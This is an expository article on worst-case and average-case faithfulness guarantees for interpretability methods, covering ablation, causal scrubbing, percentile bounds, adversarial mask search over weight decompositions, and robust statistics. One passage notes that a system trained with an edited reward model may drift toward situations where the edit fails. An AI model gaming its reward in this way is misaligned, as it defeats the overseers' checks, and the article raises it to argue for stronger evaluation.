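# Worst-case and average-case guarantees for interpretability methods

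## What it means to bound the influence of what an explanation leaves out

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does some job well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network takes from input to output. Interpretability research tries to recover them, and mechanistic interpretability does so by describing the network's internal parts and how they interact. A description that repeated every weight would not explain the network, so explanations compress. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a philosophical account of what makes such explanations good, ties compression closely to comprehension.

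The parts of a network that an explanation leaves out still run on every input. They may have little effect on any input, or they may have little effect on nearly all inputs and a large effect on a few. A guarantee for an interpretability method is a proven bound on that effect. An average-case guarantee bounds the expected mismatch between the explanation and the network over some distribution of inputs, while a worst-case guarantee bounds the mismatch on every input in a specified set.

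### Explanations and their residuals

The residual is everything in the model that an explanation discards or leaves unexplained. What it consists of depends on the kind of explanation.

A feature attribution explains a single decision by scoring each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, for its contribution to the output. The explanation consists of the parts with high scores. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients are familiar methods of this kind. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace them to the question of why a model made a particular decision. Here the residual is the rest of the input and whatever the network does with it.

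A circuit is the part of a network that seems to produce a given behaviour. It consists of nodes and edges from a graph of the whole network, where the nodes are the network's components (neurons, or the attention heads that carry information between words in a language model). In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) write $G$ for the whole graph and $C$ for the circuit. The residual is everything in $G$ outside $C$.

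A feature dictionary works on activations, the numbers that a network's components output on a given input. A small auxiliary network, often a sparse autoencoder, rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set, where each direction is hoped to represent something a person can recognise. *Circuit Tracing*, a study of an 18-layer language model, goes further by replacing parts of the network with more interpretable components of this general type. The residual is the reconstruction error, which can be large. Sharkey and colleagues report that inserting a dictionary of 16 million directions into GPT-4 raised its prediction loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Much of the error's direction and size can be predicted linearly from the original activations, so the error is not just noise.

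Weight decomposition splits the weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) set out an early version. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a later one to a language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta,$$

a sum of very simple matrices plus a remainder $\Delta$. About 10,000 of the simple pieces ended up in use across the model, and on average about 205 of them matter at any one position in a text. The residual at that position is therefore $\Delta$ together with the thousands of pieces that do not matter there, and it changes from one position to the next.

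To find out how much a residual matters, researchers ablate it: they replace its output with some other value and run the network again. The replacement may be zero, the component's mean output over a dataset, or, in resample ablation, the component's output on a different input. The choice of replacement matters. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of equal size and finds that under all three kinds of ablation, a faithfulness score can rank the worse circuit higher. On one arithmetic task, in the pairs that the score misranked under zero ablation, the higher-ranked circuit did about 25 percentage points worse on held-out behaviour.

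### A faithfulness claim as five choices

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the usual definition, which is that a circuit is faithful when the performance gap between the full model and the circuit alone is small. The word "small" leaves a lot unspecified. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds that minor, reasonable-looking changes in how one measures faithfulness often change the score significantly. A claim precise enough to prove or refute has to specify five things.

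Bounding this influence requires a distance $d$ between outputs. For language models this is usually the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and has no upper limit. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used it to test a published circuit for completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17", where any later year is correct. The divergence between the circuit's output and the network's reached 5.31 in their sample. In the ten worst cases, however, the circuit and the network had the same most likely answer, so a distance that compares only the top answers would be zero for those cases.

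A bound on the influence of the residual, which is what the explanation leaves out, requires a set of inputs. This may be a finite list, a probability distribution or a continuous region, such as every image within a certain distance of a given photograph. The bound also requires a set of values that the residual may take. Zero ablation allows only the value zero, while resample ablation allows any value that the residual takes on other inputs.

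A bound must also specify whether it limits the mean mismatch, a quantile such as the 99th percentile, or the maximum. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested a circuit in the small language model GPT-2 that identifies which of two people receives a gift. Across a million sampled pairs of prompts, they found a mean divergence of 5.15, a 99th percentile of 9.25 and a maximum of 14.64.

The last choice is the level of confidence. A proof that covers every case holds with certainty, while an estimate from a random sample holds with some probability. The figure of 14.64 is the largest value in a sample, so it is a lower bound on the true maximum and does not provide an upper bound.

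Write $f(x)$ for the network's output on input $x$ and $f_C(x)$ for the output when only the explanation $C$ is left to work and the residual has its replacement value. The average-case claim is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[d(f(x),f_C(x))\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is the distribution of inputs. The worst-case claim is

$$d(f(x),f_C(x))\le\delta\quad\text{for every }x\in X,$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs and $\delta$ the tolerance. If all the inputs that $D$ can produce lie in $X$, the worst-case claim implies the average-case one with $\varepsilon=\delta$. The converse fails, and it can fail badly.

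### One input in ten thousand

Suppose a network receives one of 10,000 equally likely inputs and outputs a single number. The residual shifts the output by 10 on one of these inputs and contributes nothing on the other 9,999. The mean error is 10/10,000, or 0.001, and the maximum error is 10.

Someone who tests the explanation on 1,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing the bad one and measuring a mean error of exactly zero. Over ten million random inputs, the system fails about 1,000 times. A user who knows the bad input and can submit it at will can make the system fail every time.

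How much can one get out of the mean alone? The standard tool is Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that is never negative:

$$P(d\ge t)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[d]}{t}.$$

If the error is at least $t$ on a fraction $p$ of inputs, those inputs contribute at least $pt$ to the mean, so $p$ cannot exceed the mean divided by $t$. With a mean of 0.001, errors of 10 or more occur on at most one input in 10,000, which is the actual rate here. Errors of 1 or more occur on at most one input in 1,000, which is ten times the actual rate. For errors of 0.001 or more, the inequality gives an uninformative upper bound of 1 on the probability.

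So a proved mean limits how common large errors are, but it does not identify the inputs on which they occur or usefully limit their size. A residual that shifts every output by 0.001 has a mean error of 0.001, and so does one that shifts the output by a million on one input in a billion. The mean limits the maximum error only if every input has a known minimum probability $p$, because then no error can exceed $\varepsilon/p$. In the example, that gives 0.001/0.0001 = 10, which is correct. But the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed reads up to 512 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,277, which makes roughly $10^{2407}$ possible full-length inputs. Some of these must have probabilities so small that dividing by them gives a bound too large to be useful.

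If the input distribution changes so that no input becomes more than $k$ times as likely, the mean error grows by at most a factor of $k$. The user who always submits the bad input makes it 10,000 times as likely, which raises the mean error from 0.001 to 10.

### Worst case over what?

A worst-case guarantee has to specify what varies. In the example, the input varied, and much of the formal work on circuits starts with this case. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit input-robust if it stays within the tolerance for every input in a continuous region, with the residual held at one fixed value.

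Their definition of a patching-robust circuit lets the residual vary instead. The inputs come from a finite list, and on each one the circuit must stay within $\delta$ of the network for every value that the removed components could take on any input in the region. Bushnaq and colleagues give a good argument for why this matters. A fake decomposition could invent a separate piece of weights for each training example that alone reproduces the network's output on that example, and label all other pieces unimportant there. Removing all the unimportant pieces at once would then give perfect output on the training data, even though the decomposition is a lookup table with no relation to how the network computes. It passes because the test uses only one setting of the residual, with everything off. Requiring the output to stay the same under any combination of removals, including partial ones,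 rules it out.

A third thing that can vary is the data used to derive the explanation. Circuit-finding algorithms start from a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and swapping a few of them can yield a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs such an algorithm on many random subsets of the examples and counts votes for each component. For components that pass the vote, it guarantees at a stated confidence that their membership in the circuit stays the same when up to $r$ examples are inserted, deleted or substituted. Influence functions in robust statistics address a similar concern by measuring how far a data point can move an estimate. The guarantee covers stability but puts no limit on $d$, so a circuit could survive every permitted edit and still match the network poorly.

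Finally, the claim can cover a set of models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) design a computation that takes the weights of a small network and returns a lower bound on its expected accuracy. They prove that the bound holds for any weights, then run the computation on the network they trained. A mistaken explanation can therefore make the bound weak but cannot make it false.

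A single claim can take the average over one of these things and the worst case over another. The accuracy in Gross and colleagues' theorem is an average over inputs, while the unexplained parts take their most harmful values (a pessimal ablation). The works so far divide up like this:

| Claim | Inputs | Values of the residual | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso | random task prompts | random, from other prompts | percentiles at a stated confidence |
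| Hadad and colleagues, input-robust | every input in a region | one fixed value | certain |
| Hadad and colleagues, patching-robust | each input on a finite list | every value reachable from a region | certain |
| Gross and colleagues | mean over all inputs | most harmful | certain |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | mean over 128 text sequences | the most harmful that a search finds | no upper bound |

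When a claim mixes the two, the order matters. Take two equally likely inputs and two possible residual values, $A$ and $B$. Value $A$ causes an error of 10 on the first input and none on the second, and $B$ does the reverse. An adversary who must pick one value for both inputs achieves a mean error of 5; one who may pick afresh for each input achieves 10. In general, with $r$ for the residual's value,

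$$\max_r\,\mathbb{E}_x[d]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_r d\big]\;\le\;\max_x\max_r d.$$

Bushnaq and colleagues' search uses the same adversarial settings for the whole batch of text, so it belongs on the left, with the mildest of the three. Even so, the KL divergence rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40.2 after 320.

### When an average is enough

A bound on the average error is enough when the inputs come from the distribution for which the bound was established, nobody selects them, and harm is proportional to error, so that many small errors are as bad as one large error of the same total size. Comparing two feature dictionaries by how well they preserve a model's usual behaviour meets these conditions. Even then, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the usual score, the share of the model's performance that survives when the dictionary's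 output replaces the real activations, does not show which part of the behaviour the residual carries.

Rare inputs invalidate the argument when a single failure is intolerable or the number of uses is large. Such inputs can be mundane. In the gift-giving task, the worst prompts often involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts but become active in romantic ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same concern in safety, where a circuit accounts for average behaviour but misses a pathway active only on adversarial or unusual prompts.

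Omissions from an explanation are a bigger problem when inputs are chosen, whether by a person or by a training process. If someone edits a reward model (a network that scores another system's behaviour during training) based on a circuit, the system being trained may drift towards situations where the edit fails, because those situations earn high reward. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls for faithfulness metrics that target the worst case in settings like this, where optimisation has produced the failure one hopes to detect.

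The largest possible set is not necessarily the right one. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an adversary with full control of the residual can exploit random interference in unused parts of the network to defeat decompositions that most people would accept. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest asking which ablations anyone would realistically perform, and on which data. That seems reasonable for a researcher who wants to edit a model, but the relevant set for security is different. An attacker who can only write prompts cannot switch components half off at will, so the values that matter are those the residual takes on some permitted input.

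## Testing on samples and searching for failures

Most faithfulness figures come from replacing the residual, running the network on a sample of inputs and averaging the resulting error. Such a sample supports exact statements about how common large errors are, but it gives only a lower bound on the size of the largest error. A deliberate search for larger errors can raise that bound considerably.

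### What the standard tests average

Resample ablation of a circuit uses inputs in pairs. The clean input $x$ is a prompt from the task, and the corrupted input $\tilde x$ is another prompt that follows the same template. The experimenter runs the whole network on $\tilde x$ and stores every component's output, then runs it again on $x$ with replacements. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each component adds its output to a running total that every later component reads, so the experimenter can treat each connection separately. If the connection from component $A$ to component $B$ belongs to the circuit, $B$ reads $A$'s output on $x$. If it does not, the experimenter subtracts that output from $B$'s input and adds $A$'s output on $\tilde x$ instead. One component can therefore pass its real output to some of its successors and a foreign one to others.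 With $f_C(x,\tilde x)$ for the result, the usual score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\tilde x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(x)\,\|\,f_C(x,\tilde x))\big],$$

which averages over the inputs and over the residual's values at once.

A circuit is a claim about which components matter. Researchers often also make claims about what information each component carries, and *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso et al., 2022) introduced a test for such claims. The test relies on the fact that a claim about a component's role implies which inputs are interchangeable for that component. *Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood Research's series of posts presenting the method, includes a convenient example, a model that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced.

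A string of brackets is balanced if the numbers of opening and closing brackets match and no bracket closes before it opens. Suppose someone claims that component $A$ computes whether the numbers match, that component $B$ computes whether any bracket closes too early, and that nothing else in the network matters. To test this, the tester draws a string $x$ from the dataset and replaces $A$'s output on $x$ with its output on a random string that agrees with $x$ on whether the numbers match. The tester replaces $B$'s output with its output on another string, which agrees with $x$ on early closing, and gives everything else its output on an unrelated string. The last part of the network makes a prediction from these combined outputs, and the tester scores it against the correct label for $x$. If the claim has several stages, the tester works back from the network's output and repeats the replacement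 at each stage.

If the claim is right, the mixture should do as well as the intact network on average. The score is the percentage of loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{model}}}\times 100\%,$$

where each $L$ is a mean loss and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after someone shuffles the network's outputs among the inputs. This is a difference between means, whereas resample ablation reports a mean of differences, and errors can cancel in the former. If scrubbing raises the loss by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the score is a perfect 100% although the prediction has changed on every input. Markov's inequality does not help here either, because a change in loss can be negative.

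Loss recovered for a feature dictionary has the same form. The tester replaces the activations at one place in a language model with the dictionary's reconstruction and measures the mean prediction loss over a large body of text. The scale runs from the loss with those activations set to zero (0%) to the intact model's loss (100%). The result is again a ratio built from mean losses, and it depends heavily on the loss used as the zero point. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues report a language model whose loss rises from 2.71 to 2.99 when they scale each piece of the weights by its estimated importance. A model that guesses uniformly among the 50,277 tokens has a loss of about 10.83, so if that is the zero point, the decomposition recovers about 97% of the loss. But the original model had already reached 2.99 after 9.4% of its training computation, so the missing 3% represents all the improvement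 from the remaining 90.6%.

Geiger (2025) describes activation patching, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders using one theory, causal abstraction, which allows for degrees of faithfulness. This makes the tests easier to compare, but researchers still have to choose which inputs to test and how to average the results.

### What a sample can prove

Sampling can bound a percentile. Let $x_p$ be the true $p$-quantile of the mismatch, the value that a fraction $p$ of all pairs stay below. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso draw $n$ independent pairs, sort the mismatches from smallest to largest, and take the one at rank $k=\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n\rceil$ as their upper bound $\hat x_p$, with $\varepsilon$ as a small safety margin. This value falls short of $x_p$ only if at least $k$ of the $n$ draws landed below $x_p$. Each draw lands there with probability $p$, so the number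 that do so follows a binomial distribution, and

$$P(\hat x_p\ge x_p)=P\big(\mathrm{Binom}(n,p)\le k-1\big).$$

The formula holds whatever the distribution of mismatches looks like. (If mismatches can tie, the confidence is at least this high.)

For the 99th percentile, with a margin of 0.005 and 99% confidence, the formula requires 1,736 samples. The bound is the value at rank 1,728, which is the ninth largest. On average, about 17 samples exceed the true 99th percentile, and the bound fails only if eight or fewer do. Because the formula is exact, it requires fewer samples than Chernoff's inequality, a standard shortcut that would require 2,978 for the same guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality would require 92,104. Higher percentiles require more samples. The 99.9th percentile, with a margin of 0.0005 and 99.9% confidence, requires 31,236.

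The largest value in the sample can also serve as the bound. The formula then reduces to $1-p^n$, so 459 samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 99% confidence, though the bound is looser.

A close relative of this calculation applies to tests with only two outcomes, pass and fail. Suppose $n$ independent trials produce no failure. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of such a clean record is

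$$(1-q)^n\le e^{-qn},$$

which drops below 5% once $q$ exceeds about $3/n$. With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is at most $3/n$. A thousand clean trials limit it to 0.3%. To rule out the one bad input in ten thousand from the earlier example, a tester needs about 30,000 clean trials.

Neither result limits the maximum, however large $n$ is. Any network could have one input of probability $10^{-12}$ on which the mismatch is a million. A sample of a million inputs would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including it. Otherwise the sample would look the same as it would without that input, so no calculation from the sample alone could distinguish the two cases. Limiting the maximum requires outside knowledge. If the inputs form a finite list short enough to run in full, the largest mismatch on the list is the true maximum. Some distances also have a ceiling by definition, though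 KL divergence does not. Some methods can estimate failure rates far below $1/n$, but they add assumptions about how the tail behaves.

The percentile bound also holds only for the distribution the sample came from, and it requires independent draws. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso made their million pairs by combining 1,000 clean inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones, so each input appears in 1,000 pairs. They suggest treating these as 1,000 independent samples, which gives 93% confidence for the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005. The exact formula strictly applies only to 1,000 pairs that share no inputs.

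### Components that a fast search misses

The tests so far start from a finished circuit. Finding one raises a sampling problem of its own, because a network has far too many components to test individually. Activation patching applies resample ablation to one component $n$ at a time and records the change $I(n)$ in some metric, such as the loss. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the component's contribution as

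$$c(n)=\big|\,\mathbb{E}[I(n)]\,\big|,$$

an average over pairs of prompts. Each measurement needs its own run of the network. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test.

Attribution patching uses a linear approximation to estimate the effect of patching each component, instead of running the model separately for each one. It multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to small changes in that output. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to produce estimates for every component. Checking the highest-ranked components with real patching can then remove false positives, but it doesn't catch components that the estimate wrongly ranks low.

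Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses. The first is that the weights that determine how much attention each token receives come from a function that is nearly flat when a weight is close to 0 or 1, so the gradient there is close to zero even if the full replacement would change the weight a lot. The second is cancellation. A component may have a direct effect of $+10$ on the output and an effect of $-9$ through later layers, for a total of 1. If the linear estimate puts the indirect effect at $-9.9$, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the linear estimate only from there on. To reduce cancellation, it repeats the backward run once for each layer with that layer's gradient set to zero, and averages the absolute values of the results.

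They then set aside the components that the estimate ranks highest, patch random subsets of the rest, and use the results to put a statistical limit on the size of any effect that the estimate missed. The reasoning is that a missed component with a large effect would belong to some of the random subsets and shift their results.

The bound applies to $c(n)$, an average. A component that changes the metric by 10 on one prompt pair in 10,000 contributes only 0.001 and would rightly go unnoticed under this definition. A component that raises the metric on half the pairs and lowers it equally on the other half contributes zero. The bound also covers only one component at a time, and many small effects can add up when an adversary controls all of them together. A later paper, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), gives each attention head a reliability score and corrects the estimates for only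 the suspect heads, using a second-order term that accounts for the curvature a linear estimate ignores.

### Three circuits on a million pairs

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso applied the percentile method to three circuits published by other researchers. Two are in GPT-2 small: the gift-giving circuit, for indirect object identification (IOI), and the greater-than circuit, which completes year ranges. The third, the docstring circuit, is in a four-layer attention-only model and predicts which parameter of a Python function the documentation will describe next. For each task they ran all one million combinations of clean and corrupted inputs, and in a separate experiment they used only the kind of pairs that the circuits' discoverers had used.

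| Circuit | Mean KL, free pairs | Maximum, free pairs | Mean KL, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If the network is certain of its answer, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 5.15 means a probability of 0.6%.

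In matched pairs, the corrupted IOI prompt keeps the place and object of the clean one and changes only the names. For docstrings only the parameter names differ, and in the year-range prompts for greater-than the event and century stay the same. Free mixing lets everything in the template vary. It raises the mean almost ninefold for IOI and 26-fold for greater-than, so the favorable averages for these two circuits depend heavily on the pairing. The maxima for IOI and docstring rise much less, by about two thirds and one fifth, so the bad cases exist with either method. With matched pairs, the worst IOI case lies more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, and reporting only the mean of 0.59 would not reveal it.

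Freely mixed pairs seem to me a fair test of the published explanation of the IOI circuit, but a harsh test of the circuit as a list of components. The explanation describes heads that find names, detect repeated ones and suppress them. None of these steps involves the place or the object, so swapping both should do no harm. But the circuit was selected using matched pairs, and a circuit for choosing between names need not include the parts that keep track of the place or the object.

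The failures are concentrated on certain objects. In the worst IOI case, the clean prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The network answered "Tiffany" and the circuit answered "them". Four of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss, two a necklace and four a basketball, although the template draws equally from eight objects. The ten pairs are not independent, since a single prompt about Erica and Justin appears in all four kiss pairs. But when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped the whole sample by object, the circuit still did especially badly on kisses and necklaces.

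For docstrings, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit often outputs "file" even though the clean function has no such parameter, which suggests that components outside the circuit also carry parameter names. The greater-than failures are milder and easier to explain. They occur when the clean year ends in a high number such as 94, which leaves few valid completions, and the corrupted year ends in 01, which makes almost all completions valid.

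### Changing the inputs or the metric

The eight objects show how narrow such a sample is. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect the circuits to do worse on inputs outside their templates. Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in 2023, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on balanced brackets and on code completion, with test sets that differed from the training data in controlled ways. They then simplified the models with common tools such as dimensionality reduction and clustering. The simplified versions matched the originals well on data like the training data, but less well on the test sets that differed from it. A percentile bound computed on data like the training data would have been correct for that data, but would not have revealed the poorer match on the other test sets.

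The ninefold gap between free and matched pairs is an example of the other weak point, the unstable metrics that Miller and colleagues documented in 2024. Some later work checks the scores themselves, as the 2026 comparison of equal-sized circuits does. Other work uses an optimiser to search for harmful ablations instead of relying on the ones the experimenter picks.

### Letting an optimiser choose the ablation

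Testing a million random pairs is a random search, so it finds only the worst case among those pairs. When the residual's values are continuous, gradient ascent works far better, because the gradient gives the direction to move each value to increase the damage. Bushnaq and colleagues use such a search when training their weight decomposition, which they call adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

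Each piece $u_cv_c^{\top}$ of a weight matrix, called a rank-one subcomponent, reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. A second network estimates, for every subcomponent at every position in the text, a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 amounts to a claim that one can remove the subcomponent there, wholly or partly, without changing the output. An importance of 1 means that it must stay. The permitted ablations multiply each subcomponent by a mask

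$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad r_c\in[0,1],$$

so $m_c$ can take any value in $[g_c,1]$. The remainder $\Delta$ always has importance 0. In the ideal case the output would stay the same for every choice of the numbers $r_c$.

Nobody can run the network on all of these choices, so training uses two substitutes. The stochastic loss estimates the average KL divergence from the original model over residual values, drawing each $r_c$ uniformly at random. The adversarial loss approximates the maximum divergence from below, using gradient ascent to choose the $r_c$ and clipping them to $[0,1]$ after every step.

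A toy calculation shows how far the worst case can be from what random sampling finds. Suppose 10,000 unimportant subcomponents each add a little noise to the output, $+1$ for half of them and $-1$ for the other half. With everything on, the noise cancels. Random masks produce a total with a standard deviation of about 29. An adversary who keeps all the positive contributions and removes all the negative ones produces a total of 5,000, which random sampling will practically never come near.

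In the appendices to the same work, Goodfire, the company behind it, reports that something similar happens in practice. Without the adversarial loss, training produced decompositions for which a search could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random. The adversarial loss takes a lot of compute, so training keeps one set of values for $r$ from batch to batch, and the optimiser updates it three times per batch. A known risk is that the adversary could get stuck at a poor local optimum, and the loss would then be low only because the adversary was weak. Goodfire therefore runs a fresh, longer search on each batch during evaluation.

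The divergence found by the fresh search depends heavily on the number of steps. It rises from 0.83 after 20 steps to 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320, with no sign of levelling off. Uniform guessing would give a divergence of roughly 8, so by 160 steps the ablated model is confidently wrong. A robustness score from such a search means little unless it is reported with the number of steps.

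### Six subcomponents and a princess

One prediction shows how much results can differ between kinds of test. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of subcomponents that yields this prediction with the others off, and found six. In this short, plausible explanation, four subcomponents carry forward the information that "princess" is female, and two respond to "lost" and favour a pronoun. The probability of "her" rises to 0.895 with only the six left on and to 0.969 with random masks on the rest, but it falls below 0.0005 with adversarial masks on the rest.

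Choosing the subcomponents under random masks kept 14 of them, but the prediction collapsed in the same way. Choosing them under adversarial masks kept 150, and "her" then held a probability of 0.443 against an adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six subcomponents are enough to produce the word but do not suppress the pathways that favour other words. They suspect that the same flaw affects much of the literature on finding subnetworks, since most of that work does not involve testing against an adversary. They have not tested those other results, but the suspicion is reasonable because, in their own example, those six scored better than the full model on both of the milder tests.

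The adversary may be too strong, because it can make a sound decomposition fail by exploiting random interference, like the total of 5,000 in the toy calculation. The evaluation search therefore has to use the same $r_c$ for every text in a batch. Masks that exploit the interference on one text will usually have little effect on the next, while a systematic defect shows up on many texts at once. Goodfire's appendices give the example of someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by switching off the subcomponents that matter in biology texts. This edit is unlikely to line up with the interference on an unrelated text, and if it did, it would spoil the model's behaviour on that text alone, whereas a systematic defect could spoil it on many unrelated subjects.

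This restriction has little effect on a single prompt, so noise may explain part of the collapse in the princess example. In the 150-part version, protecting those subcomponents from the adversary preserves most of the prediction, which suggests that noise does not explain all of the collapse.

Robustness is also useful because it lets explanations be combined. Suppose the set $S_1$ explains the output on one text and $S_2$ explains it on another. If each explanation holds for any setting of the subcomponents outside its set, then switching on everything in $S_1\cup S_2$ still gives approximately the right output on both texts. Repeating this step combines explanations of single texts into explanations of whole behaviours. If an explanation works only with everything else off, the combined set may not give the right output. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition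 is robust enough for this yet.

### Passing one test and failing another

An explanation can also come to depend on the test used in its training. VPD's training leaves out one obvious test, in which each mask equals the causal importance. According to Goodfire's appendices, training on this test would make near-perfect scores on it trivial to reach, without capturing any more of the model's computation.

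Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison with transcoders supports this. A transcoder is a wide auxiliary network with few active features that imitates one of a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Cross-layer transcoders also let a feature write to several later layers. Transcoders usually learn to reproduce activations layer by layer. Compared with transcoders trained this way, VPD loses less predictive performance for a given number of active parts, under all three ways that they count parts. But VPD has an advantage because it trains on the model's final output, so they also retrained the transcoders on that output for a fairer comparison.

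They then replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders and measured the rise in prediction loss, both when each transcoder received the original model's activations (clean inputs) and when it received activations that already contained the mistakes of earlier transcoders (propagating errors). In a third test, they replaced one layer at a time. A transcoder that faithfully copied its layer would score about the same on all three tests.

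Per-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on clean inputs, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when errors propagated. Those trained with propagating errors raised it by 0.32 at best when tested the same way, and by 1.6 to 2.2 on clean inputs. Overall, testing transcoders in the setting they weren't trained in made results 3 to 20 times worse. Goodfire attributes this to later transcoders having learned to compensate for the errors of earlier ones. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 on all three tests, though per-layer transcoders with 16 active features did better on clean inputs, at 0.23 against VPD's 0.42. A low score on the test used in training is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. Agreement across tests that training did not target is better evidence, but it still concerns only averages over text.

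### Lower bounds from search, upper bounds from proof

Any failure that a search finds is a real one. If an optimiser produces an input $x'$ and a residual value $r'$ with a mismatch of 40, then the maximum is at least 40, however crude the optimiser. A proof approaches the maximum from the other side, by computing a number $U$ that no permitted case can exceed:

$$d(x',r')\;\le\;\max_{x,\,r}\,d(x,r)\;\le\;U.$$

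A single mismatch above a tolerance $\delta$ refutes the claim that the mismatch never exceeds $\delta$, and an upper bound $U$ at or below $\delta$ proves it. Any other result leaves the question open. If a search finds no mismatch above $\delta$, it may have stopped too early. For example, with a tolerance of 1, stopping VPD's search at 20 steps would have been too early. If a proof gives a $U$ above $\delta$, the bound may be loose.

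A lower bound found in a mild adversarial setting also holds in stricter ones. VPD's search uses the mildest of the settings described earlier, so its 40.2 is also a lower bound for an adversary who may choose new masks for each text, and for the worst text in the batch. Upper bounds carry over from stricter settings to milder ones, so an upper bound proved for a batch average may not hold for each text in the batch.

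So far, there is no $U$ for VPD. Hadad and colleagues obtain one for the circuits they verify over regions of inputs, but this takes much more computation than a search. It therefore makes sense to search first, because finding one counterexample avoids the computation needed to try to prove a false claim.

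## Bounded influence in robust statistics, and certificates against changed data

A circuit depends on the examples used to find it, much as an average depends on its sample. In the 1960s, Peter Huber, Frank Hampel and other founders of robust statistics began studying how far an estimate would move if a few of the examples were different. Their definitions separate the effect of a tiny change, which is usually easy to calculate, from the effect of the worst change of a given size, which usually isn't.

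### The mean, the median and the size of the damage

The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean and a median of 3. If someone mistypes the 5 as 1,000, the mean rises to 202 but the median stays at 3.

To put this in general terms, treat an estimator as a function $T$ that takes a distribution $F$ of data and returns a number. Hampel's influence function describes what happens when a small fraction $\epsilon$ of new data, all located at one point $z$, joins the distribution:

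$$\mathrm{IF}(z;T,F)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0^+}\frac{T\big((1-\epsilon)F+\epsilon\,\delta_z\big)-T(F)}{\epsilon},$$

where $\delta_z$ is the distribution with all its mass at $z$. For the mean $\mu$, the influence is $z-\mu$, which grows without limit as $z$ moves away. For the median $m$, it matters only on which side of $m$ the new point falls, and the influence is $\pm 1/(2f(m))$, where $f(m)$ is the density of the data at the median. The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute influence over all $z$. It is infinite for the mean, and about 1.25 for the median of a standard normal distribution.

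Gross-error sensitivity covers the worst location for the bad data, but it is still a derivative, so it only describes vanishingly small amounts of bad data. Maximum bias covers a real amount. It lets a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data follow any distribution $H$ at all:

$$b(\epsilon)=\sup_H\big|T((1-\epsilon)F+\epsilon H)-T(F)\big|.$$

The breakdown point is the smallest $\epsilon$ at which $b(\epsilon)$ becomes infinite, which is 0 for the mean and 1/2 for the median. David Donoho and Huber later gave a version for finite samples, which counts how many observations must be replaced to make the estimate arbitrarily extreme. With five numbers, the count is one for the mean and three for the median.

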